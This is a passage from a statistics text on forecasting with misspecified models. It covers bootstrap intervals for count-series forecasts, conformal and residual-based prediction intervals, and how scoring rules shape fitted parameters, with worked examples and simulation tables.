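| From the fitted model | Consistent and precise | Converges to the model's best probability, which is generally wrong |
| From observed frequencies | Consistent but less precise | Consistent |

### The bootstrap, step by step

The distribution of the estimate differs across these combinations, and its variance can be awkward to calculate. Faymonville and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap.

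1. Estimate the probability from the data, by either method. Call the result $\hat P$.
2. Simulate an artificial series of the same length and apply the same method to it. Call the new estimate $\hat P^*$.
3. Repeat the second step many times and record each error, $L^*=\hat P^*-\hat P$.
4. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors, $q^*_{0.025}$ and $q^*_{0.975}$, and report the interval from $\hat P-q^*_{0.975}$ to $\hat P-q^*_{0.025}$.

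The upper quantile sets the interval's lower endpoint, and the lower quantile sets its upper endpoint, because the target is below an estimate that is too high. If $\hat P=0.60$ and the quantiles are −0.04 and 0.09, the interval runs from $0.60-0.09=0.51$ to $0.60+0.04=0.64$.

In the second step, the forecaster can resample parametrically, by simulating from the fitted model, or nonparametrically, by moving from each value to the next with the transition frequencies observed in the data. Nonparametric resampling can be combined with a forecast from the parametric model. The artificial series then resembles the real process, and the forecaster fits the same misspecified model to it as to the original data.

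Both methods centre the errors correctly for the model's best probability. Under parametric resampling, the artificial data have true parameter $\hat\theta$. Under nonparametric resampling, they have no true parameter, but their expected log-likelihood is the average over the observed transitions, which $\hat\theta$ maximises, so their pseudo-true parameter is also $\hat\theta$. The two methods differ in the spread of the errors.

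### Coverage of the true probability

Faymonville and colleagues simulated 500 series at each of four lengths, from 100 to 5,000 observations. The series came from an INAR with Poisson arrivals, an INAR with negative binomial arrivals, and an INARCH. All three processes had α = 0.5 and mean 2, and the chosen set was {1, 2}. The next table shows how often nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true probability.

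| Data | Forecast | $n=100$ | $n=500$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson INAR | Poisson INAR | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| Negative binomial INAR | Poisson INAR | 0.716 | 0.550 | 0.484 | 0.294 |
| Negative binomial INAR | INARCH | 0.548 | 0.190 | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| Negative binomial INAR | Frequencies | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| INARCH | Poisson INAR | 0.732 | 0.302 | 0.174 | 0.084 |

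The coverage of the wrong models falls as the sample size grows, as the formula predicts. But in the second row it falls too slowly for a single bias to explain. A bias of about 0.04 would account for the coverage of 0.716 at 100 observations, but it would make coverage practically zero at 5,000.

This is probably because the bias depends on the latest count, which differs from series to series. Suppose the Poisson model had the correct α and mean number of arrivals, and only the shape of the arrival distribution were wrong.

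| Latest count | True probability of {1, 2} | Poisson INAR | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.552 | +0.107 |
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.644 | +0.051 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.598 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.483 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.356 | −0.023 |

After a count of 0, even a moderate sample produces an interval that misses the truth. After a count of 2, the bias is so small that the interval would often contain the truth with 5,000 observations. An average coverage rate can therefore fail to show when a model fails.

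Maximum likelihood estimates would not converge exactly to these parameter values. Faymonville and Jentsch (2025) find in *Joint semi-parametric INAR bootstrap inference for model coefficients and innovation distribution* that assuming the wrong arrival distribution also badly distorts the estimate of α, because maximum likelihood estimates both together. Lowering α and raising the arrival rate can keep the mean at 2 while increasing the spread of the next count, so maximum likelihood may lower α when arrivals vary more than the Poisson allows.

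The frequencies avoid the bias, but their intervals are wider. For the negative binomial data, their average length is 0.441 at 100 observations, compared with 0.123 for the Poisson INAR. At 5,000 observations, the lengths are 0.070 and 0.017. A length of 0.441 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.11, roughly as large as the worst bias in the table above. With 100 observations, the wrong model may well give the more accurate estimate, even though its interval misses the truth more often. With 5,000, the frequencies are the better choice for most values of the latest count.

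The obvious estimate of the bias is the model's probability minus the observed frequency. Subtracting this estimate from the model's probability gives the observed frequency, so the corrected forecast has the long interval rather than the model's short one.

### Coverage of the model's best probability

Faymonville and colleagues also checked how often the bootstrap intervals from a Poisson INAR model contained the best probability that model could give, which they approximated from a series of one million observations.

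| Data | Resampling | $n=100$ | $n=500$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial INAR | Nonparametric | 0.892 | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Negative binomial INAR | Parametric | 0.872 | 0.922 | 0.890 | 0.914 |
| INARCH | Nonparametric | 0.898 | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| INARCH | Parametric | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.922 | 0.924 |

Nonparametric resampling gives better coverage in all eight comparisons, though by at most four percentage points. With 500 series, each coverage rate has a standard error of about one point, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The interval lengths are more informative. For the negative binomial data, the nonparametric intervals are about 8% longer than the parametric ones at most sample sizes. If that extra length is needed for 95% coverage, the parametric intervals should cover about 93%, which roughly matches the simulations. When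 the Poisson INAR model is correct, the two kinds of resampling give almost identical results, so there is almost no disadvantage to using the nonparametric kind.

The mathematics in the July 2025 paper does not fully explain this difference. Even for a misspecified model, the paper gives the estimator's limiting covariance as the inverse of the expected second derivative of the log-likelihood. Apart from the sign, this is $H^{-1}$ instead of the sandwich covariance. The version in Faymonville's dissertation has the same formula. TRR 391, a research centre that helped fund the work, still listed only the 2025 working paper in October 2026.

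Parametric resampling produces data for which the fitted model is correct, so $J$ equals $H$ in those data. The parametric bootstrap therefore reproduces the inverse information of the fitted model, whatever the real variance of the score is. Nonparametric resampling keeps the real transitions, so the score has approximately its real variance and the bootstrap reproduces the sandwich covariance.

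Independent counts are a special case in which the latest value doesn't matter, so the emergency calls provide a simple check. Simulating from the fitted Poisson distribution gives the estimated mean a variance of $2/n$. Resampling the observed nights gives $4/n$, which is correct. The formula in the paper gives $2/n$ for both methods.

If the data do not come from an INAR, the interval from parametric resampling does not in general have the right asymptotic coverage of the model's best probability, because the simulated errors have the wrong variance. The correction therefore affects Faymonville and colleagues' conclusion that it does. Their argument for nonparametric resampling still holds if the sandwich covariance replaces the printed one. Their proof for nonparametric resampling also assumes that dependence fades quickly and that the counts have slightly more than twelve finite moments.

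Nonparametric resampling can also give the wrong variance, because it preserves only the transitions from one value to the next. In the running example, neighbouring values are jointly normal with correlation 0.4, so a simulation that uses only one-step transitions produces an AR(1) with φ = 0.4. The bootstrap variance of $\hat\varphi$ is then $0.84/n$, the same as from the fitted AR(1), instead of the correct $0.622/n$. With a latest value of 2 and 100 observations, the interval's half-width would be 0.36 instead of 0.31. The moving block bootstrap, or transitions that depend on several past values, can preserve more of the dependence in the series.

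### Very small probabilities

A confidence interval for the probability of a rare event can extend below zero. Faymonville and colleagues give an example with weekly counts of active drilling rigs in Alaska from 1990 to 1997. After a week with no active rigs, the forecast probability of two or more the next week is 0.0072 under a Poisson INAR model, and its bootstrap interval runs from −0.0067 to 0.0115.

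The percentile method avoids this by taking the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated estimates $\hat P^*$ themselves, which always lie between zero and one. Here the interval is 0.0038 to 0.0121. In simulations of a correctly specified Poisson INAR model, with 10 as the only value in the chosen set, the method's coverage is also much closer to 95% in small samples. At 100 observations it is 0.962, compared with 0.750 for the basic method.

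A confidence interval can cover a sensible range even if the model is wrong. For the same event, the estimate from the observed frequencies is 0.034, almost five times the Poisson estimate, with a percentile interval from 0 to 0.091. That interval contains the Poisson interval, so we can't tell from the 417 weeks of data which estimate is better.

### An application to transaction counts

The data are clearer in a second application, which uses 404 daily counts of transactions in structured financial products from February 2017 to August 2019. Deutsche Börse supplied the counts. An earlier test by Faymonville, Jentsch and Christian Weiß had not rejected the INAR structure of survivors and new arrivals. But the counts varied too much for Poisson arrivals, and a geometric distribution seemed to fit better. The table gives the estimated probabilities for the day after a day without transactions.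 The intervals for the two models and for the frequencies all use nonparametric resampling.

| Forecast | No transactions | 95% interval | Two transactions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson INAR | 0.320 | 0.260–0.382 | 0.208 | 0.182–0.237 |
| Geometric INAR | 0.493 | 0.455–0.525 | 0.127 | 0.119–0.137 |
| Frequencies | 0.488 | 0.402–0.575 | 0.132 | 0.068–0.182 |

The geometric model agrees closely with the frequencies and gives much shorter intervals. The Poisson model puts the probability of another day without transactions about 17 percentage points lower. Parametric resampling would give it an interval of 0.272 to 0.368. Nonparametric resampling makes the interval 28% longer, but it still lies entirely below the one from the frequencies. Faymonville and colleagues call such longer intervals "more honest", which is fair if the target is the best probability the model can give,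 but they would still mislead a trader who wants the true probability.

They also take the similarity of the two bootstrap intervals for the geometric model as a sign that the model describes the data well. Like the information matrix test, this comparison can miss errors in the dynamics, and it misses them in the running example. Agreement with the observed frequencies is better evidence here because it concerns the forecast itself.

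Faymonville and Jentsch compromise between the fully parametric model and the frequencies. They keep the assumption that each item survives with a fixed probability but estimate the arrival distribution without assuming a shape. All observations then contribute to the forecast, whatever the latest count. If the INAR structure is right, then as the sample grows their bootstrap intervals shorten and the coverage approaches 95%. If it is wrong, the forecast is again biased.

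### The last observation has two roles

So far we have treated the latest observation as fixed in the forecast formula and let the estimate vary from sample to sample. In practice, the estimate also depends on that observation, so $\hat\varphi$ has a slightly different distribution among series whose latest observation is 2, for example, than among all series.

The size of this effect can be worked out for the running example. In large samples,

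$$\hat\varphi-0.4\approx\frac{1}{1.25\,n}\sum_t u_t\,y_{t-1},\qquad u_t=y_t-0.4\,y_{t-1}.$$

Given that $y_n=x$, all terms except the last still have mean zero. The value before the last is normal with mean $0.4x$ and variance 1.05, so the last term has mean

$$0.4x^2-0.4\,(0.16x^2+1.05)=0.336x^2-0.42 .$$

At $x=2$ this raises the expected estimate by $0.74/n$. With 100 observations the shift is 0.007, less than a tenth of the standard error of 0.079. The shift shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard error like $1/\sqrt n$, so the forecaster can ignore the shift in large-sample intervals when dependence is short. The forecaster could also leave the last two observations out of the estimation, which in this example would make the estimate exactly independent of $y_n$, because values two or more periods apart are independent.

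A more basic problem arises when we condition on the entire past, as the best forecast does, because this fixes both the estimate and the interval. The interval then either contains the conditional mean or does not, and no sampling variation is left from which to calculate a 95% probability. The coverage rates for the running example avoid this problem because they are calculated by fixing only the latest value and the preceding shock and letting the earlier data vary.

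Faymonville and colleagues take a similar approach. Their target is the probability of $S$ after a given value $x$, which is a fixed number for each $x$. They therefore let each artificial series end at any value, but evaluate every bootstrap forecast at the observed value. A bootstrap for the next observation itself commonly makes the artificial series end at the observed value, because the next observation is random given that value.

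Forecasting after an unusual last value is still difficult in finite samples. If counts are Poisson with mean 2, a count of 7 occurs only three or four times in 1,000 observations. After such a count, the frequency estimate is based on a handful of cases, or on none if the value is new. A parametric model still produces a forecast with a short interval, but it relies on the assumed distribution where there is the least data to check it.

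## Prediction intervals for the future observation

Misspecification usually harms a prediction interval less than a confidence interval, because noise keeps a prediction interval wide and the forecaster can estimate its width from past errors, which already include the effects of misspecification. The prediction interval can still cover the outcome too rarely after some histories, or miss mostly on one side.

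### Coverage on average and given the past

Average coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, averaged over all the histories the process could produce. Conditional coverage is the same probability given the observed history. An interval with 95% average coverage may cover 99% of outcomes after some histories and 80% after others.

In the running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, the best one-step forecast has normal errors with variance 1.05. In large samples the 95% interval is therefore $0.4y_n\pm2.01$, and its average coverage is 95%. Given the whole past, however, the next observation has variance 1 and a mean that differs from the forecast by some amount $B$. The conditional coverage is

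$$\Phi(2.01-B)-\Phi(-2.01-B).$$

| True mean minus forecast, $B$ | Coverage | Outcome above the interval | Outcome below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.22 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.45 | 93.3% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.67 | 90.6% | 9.0% | 0.4% |

The difference is 0.45 if the latest value is 2 and the preceding shock was −1. Differences at least this large, in either direction, occur about 4% of the time. Coverage falls by less than two percentage points, but outcomes above the interval occur more than twice as often as the intended 2.5%. This matters to an electricity company that sets its reserve capacity by the upper limit.

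Two steps ahead, even the average coverage is slightly too low, at 94.4%, because the fitted model gives an error variance of $1.05(1+0.4^2)=1.218$ when the true variance is 1.282 (see "Forecasting several steps ahead"). After a latest value of 2, coverage is 93.7%.

A forecaster can't check conditional coverage for each history, because an exact history does not recur. But a better model of the mean can improve conditional coverage. Adding a second lag, for example, reduces the standard deviation of $B$ from 0.22 to 0.11 and makes the interval 2% narrower.

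### When the distribution has the wrong shape

A Gaussian interval can have the wrong average coverage even if the mean and variance are right. Suppose the data follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.4, and each shock is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and then reduced by 1. The shocks have mean zero and variance one but are strongly skewed. A normal likelihood recovers the coefficient and the variance, so in large samples the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96.

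| Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Outcome above the interval | Outcome below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0 |
| 95% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0 |
| 99% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0 |

The 95% interval has almost the right coverage, but only by coincidence, and all of its misses are on one side. The 99% interval misses nearly three times as often as intended. These are large-sample values, so more data will not correct them. They hold whatever the past observations were, because the mean is correct and the shocks are independent of the past.

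The same problem affects some time-series foundation models, which developers train on many series and users apply to new ones without refitting. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) find that two-thirds of the recent models they survey produce only point forecasts or the parameters of a distribution. The developer chooses the distribution's family before training, and intervals from a normal family are poorly calibrated on skewed or heavy-tailed data. Perez-Diaz and colleagues doubt that a single family can be justified for arbitrary series.

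### Resampling the residuals

Forecasters can use the model's residuals instead of assuming a normal distribution. Pan and Politis (2016) developed a family of such methods in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear and nonparametric autoregressions*. For an AR(1), their forward bootstrap works as follows.

1. Estimate $\varphi$, compute the residuals, and subtract their mean.
2. Simulate an artificial series from the fitted model with shocks drawn at random from the residuals. Re-estimate the coefficient from it and call the result $\hat\varphi^*$.
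3. Draw another residual $u^*$. Starting from the real latest observation, compute an artificial outcome $\hat\varphi y_n+u^*$ and an artificial forecast $\hat\varphi^*y_n$, and record the outcome minus the forecast.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recorded errors to the real forecast.

Each recorded error is $u^*+(\hat\varphi-\hat\varphi^*)y_n$, which includes noise and estimation error. Ordinary residuals tend to be smaller than real forecast errors because the model was fitted to the same observations. The forecaster can correct for this with predictive residuals, each computed by leaving one observation out of the estimation and then predicting it.

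Wu and Politis (2024), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Nonlinear Autoregressive Models*, extend the method to nonlinear models. They prove that coverage given the latest observations approaches the intended level, assuming that the mean and variance functions have the right form, the number of lags is known, and the shocks are independent. In their simulations of a model whose coefficient depends on the sign of the last value, intervals based on simple residual quantiles covered 91.7% of outcomes with 50 observations. The full method with predictive residuals covered 94.0%, and its intervals were 9% wider. With 400 observations, the two methods gave almost the same results.

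Novoa and Sánchez-Sellero (2025), in *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, compare several methods on 500 series from an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6. They draw 1,000 future values for each series to estimate coverage given that series. The table shows averages for nominal 95% one-step intervals based on 50 observations. The skewed shocks have a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom.

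| Interval | Coverage, normal shocks | Length | Coverage, skewed shocks | Below / above | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 93.3% | 3.81 | 94.3% | 0.2% / 5.5% | 12.16 |
| Pan and Politis | 94.3% | 4.10 | 95.5% | 1.8% / 2.7% | 13.14 |
| Novoa and Sánchez-Sellero | 94.3% | 4.13 | 95.2% | 1.7% / 3.1% | 13.03 |
| True distribution known | 95.0% | 3.92 | 95.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 11.97 |

The bootstrap intervals improve average coverage a little and the balance between the two sides a lot, but they are 7–8% longer. Novoa and Sánchez-Sellero's method estimates the coefficients by least absolute deviations and replaces the artificial series with random weights on the real observations. With normal shocks, its three-step-ahead intervals covered 94.2% of outcomes, compared with 93.5% for Pan and Politis's method and 92.1% for the Gaussian interval.

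Coverage varied between series even though all these methods used a correct model. With normal shocks, the coverage of Pan and Politis's interval had a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. The misspecification in the running example makes conditional coverage vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. With 50 observations, estimation error can therefore affect conditional coverage more than misspecification does, but only estimation error shrinks with more data.

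Residual resampling does not correct wrong dynamics. In the running example, the one-step interval still covers 95% on average and about 93% when the mean is off by 0.45. The two-step interval is still based on a variance of 1.218 in large samples, because resampling draws future shocks independently although the AR(1)'s actual errors are correlated. Resampling also overstates the variance of $\hat\varphi$. Such an error can matter for the confidence intervals that Faymonville and colleagues study, but with 100 observations and a latest value of 2, it changes the prediction interval's width by less than half a percent.

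If the forecaster's only mistake is the number of lags, the bootstrap can include the choice of model. Lu and Wang build intervals from the bootstrap distribution of the orders of an ARMA model. This could help in the running example, since a first-order moving average is an ARMA model. It would not help with a process outside the ARMA family.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on data that the forecaster did not use for fitting. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

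1. Fit any forecasting model to the first part of the series.
2. Forecast each of the remaining $n_1$ observations and sort the absolute errors.
3. For 95% coverage, take the error with rank $0.95(n_1+1)$, rounded up, and report the new forecast plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration errors, the cutoff for a 95% interval is the 95th smallest error. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the next error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The interval then covers the outcome with probability at least 95%, however bad the model is.

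Time-series errors are generally not exchangeable, but Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, show that the loss is small if dependence fades quickly. For a stationary series and a model with $L$ lags, average coverage falls short of the nominal level $1-\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{L+j+\alpha k}{n_1+1-L-k}+2\big(\beta(j)+\beta(k)\big).$$

Here $\beta(j)$ measures the dependence that remains between two parts of the series when $j$ observations separate them. The forecaster may choose the gaps $j$ and $k$ that give the best bound. In the running example, observations two periods apart are independent, so $\beta(1) = 0$. With one lag, both gaps equal to one and 100 calibration observations, the loss is at most 2.05/99, and average coverage is at least 92.9%. With 1,000 calibration observations, average coverage is at least 94.8%. Barber and Pananjady also construct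 series whose loss is a fixed fraction of their bound for a model fitted on separate data, so no bound of this kind that holds for all such series can be much tighter.

This guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but only for average coverage. In the running example, the one-step conformal interval converges to the Gaussian one and has the same weakness after unusual histories. For two-step forecasts, calibrating on two-step errors makes the interval reflect the real variance of 1.282. This restores average coverage to 95% and makes the interval 2.6% wider.

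With the exponential shocks from the earlier example, the large-sample intervals compare as follows.

| Method | Interval around the forecast | Below / above | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.96 to +1.96 | 0 / 5.2% | 3.92 |
| Residual quantiles | −0.97 to +2.69 | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.66 |
| Conformal, absolute errors | −2.00 to +2.00 | 0 / 5.0% | 3.99 |

Conformal calibration with absolute errors corrects the interval's overall coverage but not the miss rate on each side. The forecaster can correct both by calibrating the upper and lower limits separately.

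When volatility changes, an interval of constant width also covers too often in calm periods and too rarely in turbulent ones. Suppose the error standard deviation is 1 in calm periods and 2 in turbulent ones, each half of the time. A constant interval with 95% average coverage is the forecast ±3.30, which covers 99.9% of outcomes in calm periods and 90.1% in turbulent ones. If the forecaster can predict the volatility, dividing past errors by the predicted volatility before calibration gives 95% coverage in both and makes the intervals 11% narrower on average.

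Even a valid interval may miss more often than intended in a short evaluation period. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive the large-sample distribution of realised coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals over $m$ test periods. Under short-range dependence its standard error is

$$\sigma_{\text{cov}}\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1m},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{cov}}^2$ is the long-run variance of an indicator that equals one when the interval covers the outcome. For independent errors, a 90% interval and 100 observations in each period, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. A realised coverage of 85% is then weak evidence of a problem. If dependence doubles the long-run variance, the standard error rises to 6 points. Zhai and colleagues also show that the normal approximation can fail if dependence fades so slowly that the autocovariances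 have an infinite sum.

The calibration sample must also be large enough. *pyconformal*, a 2026 paper on a software package of the same name, tests 90% intervals on a river series, using the same automatic forecasting model throughout. With the statsforecast library's default calibration, which uses two past windows, the intervals covered 63.4% of outcomes. With ten windows they covered 79.5%. *pyconformal* reached 90.0% by recalibrating at every forecast date on all errors known by then. Two windows are far too few because each gives only one error per horizon, and even the larger of two exchangeable errors exceeds the next one only two-thirds of the time.

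Recalibration is also useful if the process changes. In simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered only about 84% of outcomes after the model acquired a new systematic error. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, stayed near 90%. It updates the miss rate used for the next interval by

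$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where α is the target miss rate and $\text{miss}_t$ is one after a miss and zero otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while a success raises the rate by 0.005. Over 1,000 periods, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever the data. The guarantee is for the long-run share only, so a long run of misses can be offset by later intervals that are needlessly wide, or even infinite.

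### Bayesian intervals for slight misspecification

Müller and Stock (2011), in *Forecasts in a Slightly Misspecified Finite Order VAR*, try to predict the part of the outcome that an autoregression misses. They assume local misspecification, a theoretical device in which the model's error shrinks as the sample grows, here in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The error then stays comparable in size to sampling noise, so the data provide some information about it but never enough to determine it exactly.

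Müller and Stock's method starts from the spectrum of the autoregression's errors, which describes how much of the variance comes from slow and fast cycles. Unpredictable errors have a flat spectrum. Müller and Stock put a normal prior on small departures of the log-spectrum from flatness. In large samples the information in the data about these departures is also approximately normal, so the posterior has a closed form. The posterior gives a predicted error, which the forecaster adds to the autoregressive forecast, and the variance for a prediction interval.

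A simplified version with one possible departure shows the effect. In the running example, the next error depends on the part of $y_{n-1}$ that $y_n$ does not predict, with a coefficient of −0.19. With 100 observations, the estimate of this coefficient has a standard error of about 0.1, and if the prior standard deviation is also 0.1, the posterior mean is half the estimate. If the estimate is −0.19, the latest value is 2 and the previous one was −1, the unpredicted part of $y_{n-1}$ is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The correction is then −0.095 × −1.8 ≈ 0.17, which raises the forecast from 0.80 to 0.97. If the true mean is 1.25, this removes more than a third of the bias. Uncertainty about the coefficient adds only 0.016 to a forecast variance of about one, so the interval widens by less than 1%.

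Under the prior and the normal model, such an interval has the right coverage conditional on the observed data, averaged over the departures that remain plausible under the posterior. For one fixed departure, coverage can be too high or too low, and the interval does not correct for a wrong assumption about the shape of the shock distribution. Müller and Stock applied the method to 132 monthly US macroeconomic series and found that it improved on autoregressive forecasts by about as much as their theory predicted. This is evidence of better point forecasts, but it does not establish the coverage of the intervals.

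*Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel, 2025) studies vector autoregressions, which model several series together, and replaces the exact likelihood with a coarsened one that allows for misspecification of unknown form. A common way to coarsen a likelihood is to raise it to a power between zero and one, which has roughly the effect of a smaller sample. A power of one half doubles the posterior variance of the parameters in large samples. In the running example with 100 observations and a latest value of 2, doubling the variance of φ widens the one-step interval by only 1.5%, because most of the width comes from noise in the next observation.

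## How the choice of loss changes the fitted model and the ranking of forecasts

A forecaster may fit a model with one criterion and judge its forecasts with another. If the model is correct, all the standard criteria lead to the same parameter in large samples, but if it is misspecified, each criterion generally has its own pseudo-true parameter. The ranking of two forecasts can then also depend on the loss used to compare them.

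### One model, several best parameters

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution has a higher expected score than any other forecast. If a model family contains the true distribution, the true parameter therefore maximises the expected score under every strictly proper rule. If it does not, which member of the family has the highest expected score can depend on the rule.

The log score is the log of the forecast density at the outcome, and fitting a model by maximizing it is maximum likelihood. The censored likelihood score focuses on a region that the forecaster chooses, such as the upper tail. It equals the log score when the outcome falls inside the region, and otherwise the log of the total probability that the forecast puts outside it.

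Suppose repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and the forecaster fits a normal distribution. The log score selects the true mean and standard deviation, which are both 1. Now let the region be the longest 10% of repairs, those above 2.30 hours. The time in excess of 2.30 is again exponential with mean 1, so with $a=(2.30-\mu)/\sigma$ the expected censored score is, up to a constant,

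$$0.1\left[-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\Big(a^2+\frac{2a}{\sigma}+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\right]+0.9\log\Phi(a).$$

Its maximum is at a mean of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 2.20.

| Repair time | True probability | Log-score fit | Tail-score fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 59.4% |
| Above 2.30 hours | 10% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| Above 4.61 hours | 1% | 0.016% | 0.98% |
| Above 6.91 hours | 0.1% | 0.0000002% | 0.036% |

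The tail fit puts most of its probability on negative repair times, which are impossible. But its expected tail score is −0.427, close to the true distribution's −0.425 and better than the log-score fit's −0.498. On the log score, the log-score fit does better, with −1.42 against −2.05 for the tail fit.

The running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, is an exception. The AR(1) with φ = 0.4 and error variance 1.05 gives the correct distribution for the next value given the latest one, so it is the best AR(1) under every strictly proper score for one-step forecasts. A longer horizon changes the best parameter values even under squared error, as "Forecasting several steps ahead" shows.

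### Binary outcomes and the decisions behind a score

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can be interpreted directly in terms of decisions. Suppose a person's loss is $c$ from a false alarm and $1-c$ from a missed event. If the event has probability $p$, the expected loss is $c(1-p)$ from acting and $(1-c)p$ from not acting, so the person should act when $p$ exceeds $c$. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a fisherman who stays ashore if the probability of a storm is above 0.25 and a restaurant owner who cuts staff only if it is above 0.75.

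Every proper score for a binary event is a weighted average of these costs over all cutoffs, with some weight function $\nu(c)$. The next table compares the weights at a low and a high cutoff with the weight at 0.5.

| Score | $\nu(c)$ | Relative weight at 0.05 | Relative weight at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $1/[c(1-c)]$ | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Brier (squared error) | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Low-cutoff | $1/c$ | 10 | 0.53 |
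| High-cutoff | $1/(1-c)$ | 0.53 | 10 |

The derivative of such a score with respect to the forecast is $\nu(p)(y-p)$. If the model's probability is $p(x\theta)$ and the true one is $p_0(x)$, the pseudo-true parameter therefore solves

$$E\big[\nu(p)\,(p_0-p)\,p'\,x\big]=0 .$$

The weights do not matter when the model is correct, because $p_0-p$ is then zero at every $x$. When the model is misspecified, reducing the error at some values of $x$ increases it at others, and $\nu$ determines how much weight each error gets.

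Elliott and colleagues calculated the resulting parameters for a logit model with a single slope and no intercept, using samples of a million observations.

| True log-odds | Range of $x$ | Log | Brier | Low-cutoff | High-cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5x+0.2x^3$ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $-0.5x+0.2x^2$ | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| $-0.5x+0.2x^3$ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
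| $\sqrt x$ | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The slopes in the first row agree because of symmetry. In a logit model $p'=p(1-p)$, so the log score gives the equation $E[(p_0-p)x]=0$, and the low-cutoff score multiplies the term inside the expectation by $1-p$. If the true and fitted probabilities at $-x$ are one minus those at $x$, then $(p_0-p)x$ is the same at both points and the two weights sum to one. When $x$ is also distributed symmetrically around zero, the weighted expectation is half the unweighted one, so both equations have the same solution. The same argument applies to the high-cutoff score but not to the Brier score, whose slope is only approximately equal here. Elliott and colleagues prove the result for any mixture of the log and low-cutoff scores, but consider the symmetry conditions too restrictive for most applications.

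In the third row, the choice of loss affects decisions. At $x=2$ the true probability is 0.65, but the log-score fit gives 0.77 and the Brier fit gives 0.73, so the restaurant owner would cut staff using the log-score fit but not the Brier fit. At some high cutoffs, the log score and another symmetric score lead to different decisions with probability of about 15% in the third design and 17.5% in the fourth.

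Fitting by the evaluation score has a less clear advantage when there is little data. In simulations with 120 observations per estimate, it beat maximum likelihood in more than half of the samples for 13 of 20 combinations of score and process. These counts do not measure the size of the gains.

### When fitting by the evaluation score pays

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, ask the same question about distributions of financial returns. They simulated returns from a GARCH(1,1) process with Student's $t$ errors and fitted an ARCH(1) model with normal errors, in which the variance depends only on the previous return. They fitted the model separately by each of six scores, starting with 1,000 observations and adding one at a time. They evaluated 5,000 one-step forecasts by all six scores. In a second version, they fixed the model's mean at zero.

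The table shows the average censored score for the lowest 10% of returns, where higher is better.

| Degrees of freedom of the errors | Log-score fit | Tail-score fit | Log-score fit, mean fixed | Tail-score fit, mean fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.568 | −0.520 | −0.568 | −0.565 |
| 10 | −0.533 | −0.530 | −0.533 | −0.534 |
| 30 | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.525 | −0.526 |

Fitting by the tail score gives a large gain when the mean is free and the tails are very heavy, but the gain almost disappears as the errors approach normality. If the mean is fixed, there is hardly any gain even with three degrees of freedom. Martin and colleagues conclude that a score achieves its purpose only if the model is sufficiently compatible with the process. When it is, the gain grows with the degree of misspecification.

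In the repair-time example, fitting the normal distribution to the upper tail moved its centre far to the left and doubled its spread. If the forecaster fixes the mean at 1, optimising the tail score changes only the standard deviation, which rises to 1.32. The expected tail score is then −0.459, so the forecaster keeps a little over half of the gain from the unrestricted fit.

With unlimited data, the parameter that maximises a score does at least as well on that score as any other parameter of the same model. The slightly lower scores in the last column therefore come from estimation error, which outweighs a negligible gain. Gains can also be hard to establish. With three degrees of freedom and a free mean, Martin and colleagues needed more than 1,500 forecasts to show statistically that a tail-score fit beat the log-score fit when both were judged by that tail score.

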